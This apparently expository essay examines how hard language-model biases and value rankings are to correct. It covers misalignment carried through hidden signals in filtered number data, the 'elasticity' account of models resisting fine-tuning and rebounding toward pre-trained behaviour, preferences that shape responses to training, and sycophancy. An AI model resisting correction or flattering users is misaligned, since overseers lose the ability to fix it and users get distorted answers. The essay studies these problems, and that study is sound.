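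Developers cannot always tell from the training data what a model will learn. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every response containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Data meant to correct one preference might similarly pass on other dispositions of the model that produced it.

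### Why a correction may not last

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning is shallow because language models are *elastic*. Pre-trained models tend to keep what they learned from the huge pre-training dataset (resistance), and fine-tuned models tend to return toward their pre-trained behavior when given conflicting training (rebound).

Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pre-training text, and D₂ a much smaller one, such as the examples used to train the assistant. If developers add a small amount of other data, the model fits both datasets less well. Up to a constant factor, the theory gives

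(rate of loss on D₂) = (|D₁|/|D₂|) × (rate of loss on D₁).

If the pre-training text is 1,000 times as large as the assistant data, the model should therefore lose its fit to the assistant data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model is trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers normally train in stages.

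To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three copies of each during training. They then trained the copies on each other's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's answers than the other way round. With Llama 2 7B and a dataset of general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 when they trained the second copy on the first copy's answers and 0.202 when they trained the first on the second's. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

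A lower loss may mean that a model returns to its earlier state more easily than it moves forward. It could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were more predictable for any model, because the two directions of training used different texts. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

The rebound experiments are easier to interpret. Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe replies to users, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models with more good training were better before the bad training, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pre-trained state. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. However, the largest model in the size comparison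 had only 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the size trend continues in leading models.

These results apply to anything a model learned from a large amount of data, which could include an order effect as well as a ranking, so they don't show that a stable ranking is especially hard to correct. The theory suggests that how hard a pattern is to correct depends more on how much text supports it than on whether it is coherent. A lot of text probably supports a preference for curing diseases over receiving coffee mugs, but it is much less clear how much supports a particular exchange rate between Japanese and American lives.

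The theory may also explain why emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code was tiny compared with GPT-4o's earlier training, including its training as an assistant. If the theory is right, further training would remove the recently learned misalignment first. By the same reasoning, Llama would easily lose the preferences it learned from 10,196 questions. Someone could test this by fine-tuning the retrained model on unrelated tasks and asking the assembly's questions again.

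Elasticity doesn't require a model to have goals or care about keeping them. Greenblatt and other researchers reported in 2024 that a model's existing preferences can also affect how it responds to training, although later work suggests this varies between models. If a stated dislike of change made retraining harder, models with low corrigibility scores should need more training examples than similar models with high scores.

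### Is a local bias any easier to remove?

It is hard to judge how difficult value rankings are to correct without comparing them with context-dependent biases. If order and wording effects return after fine-tuning as often as rankings do, rankings are not especially difficult to correct.

Averaging answers over both orders doesn't change the model, so it can't show how hard an order effect is to remove. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models, which suggests that ordinary progress in training reduces them, though it hasn't eliminated them.

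Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide broader evidence on removing biases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to fix ten problems in small open-weight models. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

One of the ten problems was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else. This is clearly a context-dependent bias, because the user's opinion doesn't change the facts. Another was social bias, in which a person's demographic group affects what the model writes. Social bias is harder to classify, since it could come from a stable preference between groups or from a reaction to particular wordings.

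For all ten problems, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also appeared in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and in nearly all tests with simulated conversations of one to five turns. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. That result is a reason to doubt that the effects of the citizen-assembly training, which used a single question format, would carry over to other formats.

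The corrections reduced the problems but didn't eliminate them. Chen and colleagues measure progress as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closes:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

Averaged over several benchmarks, the full system closed 23.3% of the gap for sycophancy in one comparison and 29.4% in another. By the same formula, the citizen-assembly training closed 65% of the gap between 73.2% and 100%. Based on these figures, taken at face value, a ranking was easier to change than a context-dependent bias.

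That conclusion would be premature. Mazeika and colleagues tested their model on the kind of question they had trained it on. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with different formats, using an average that heavily penalizes failure on any one of them. The assembly's votes also came from a larger model, which Chen and colleagues did not allow as a source of training data. The two experiments also used different models and amounts of training.

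Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They did try a more capable target, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the ten problems to 65%, while the released model scored 72%. So a small dataset can make a large difference even in an advanced model, although this version had less earlier training to overcome than the released model would.

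No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of correction directly. Such a study would start with one model that has both a strong order effect and an unequal exchange rate between lives. Researchers would train one copy to ignore the order of the options and another to value the lives equally, using the same number of examples for each. They would measure how much each problem shrank on new outcomes, in new formats and in other languages, then train both copies on unrelated tasks to see which problem returned faster.

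Keeping the two corrections separate might be difficult, because removing a context-dependent bias can affect the underlying preferences. Consistency training, for example, aims to reduce wording effects by teaching a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it can reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has. If Model C prefers x in English and y in French, consistency training could make it prefer either x or y in both languages. Developers who didn't check which one it settled on could turn a context-dependent bias into a stable preference for the wrong option.
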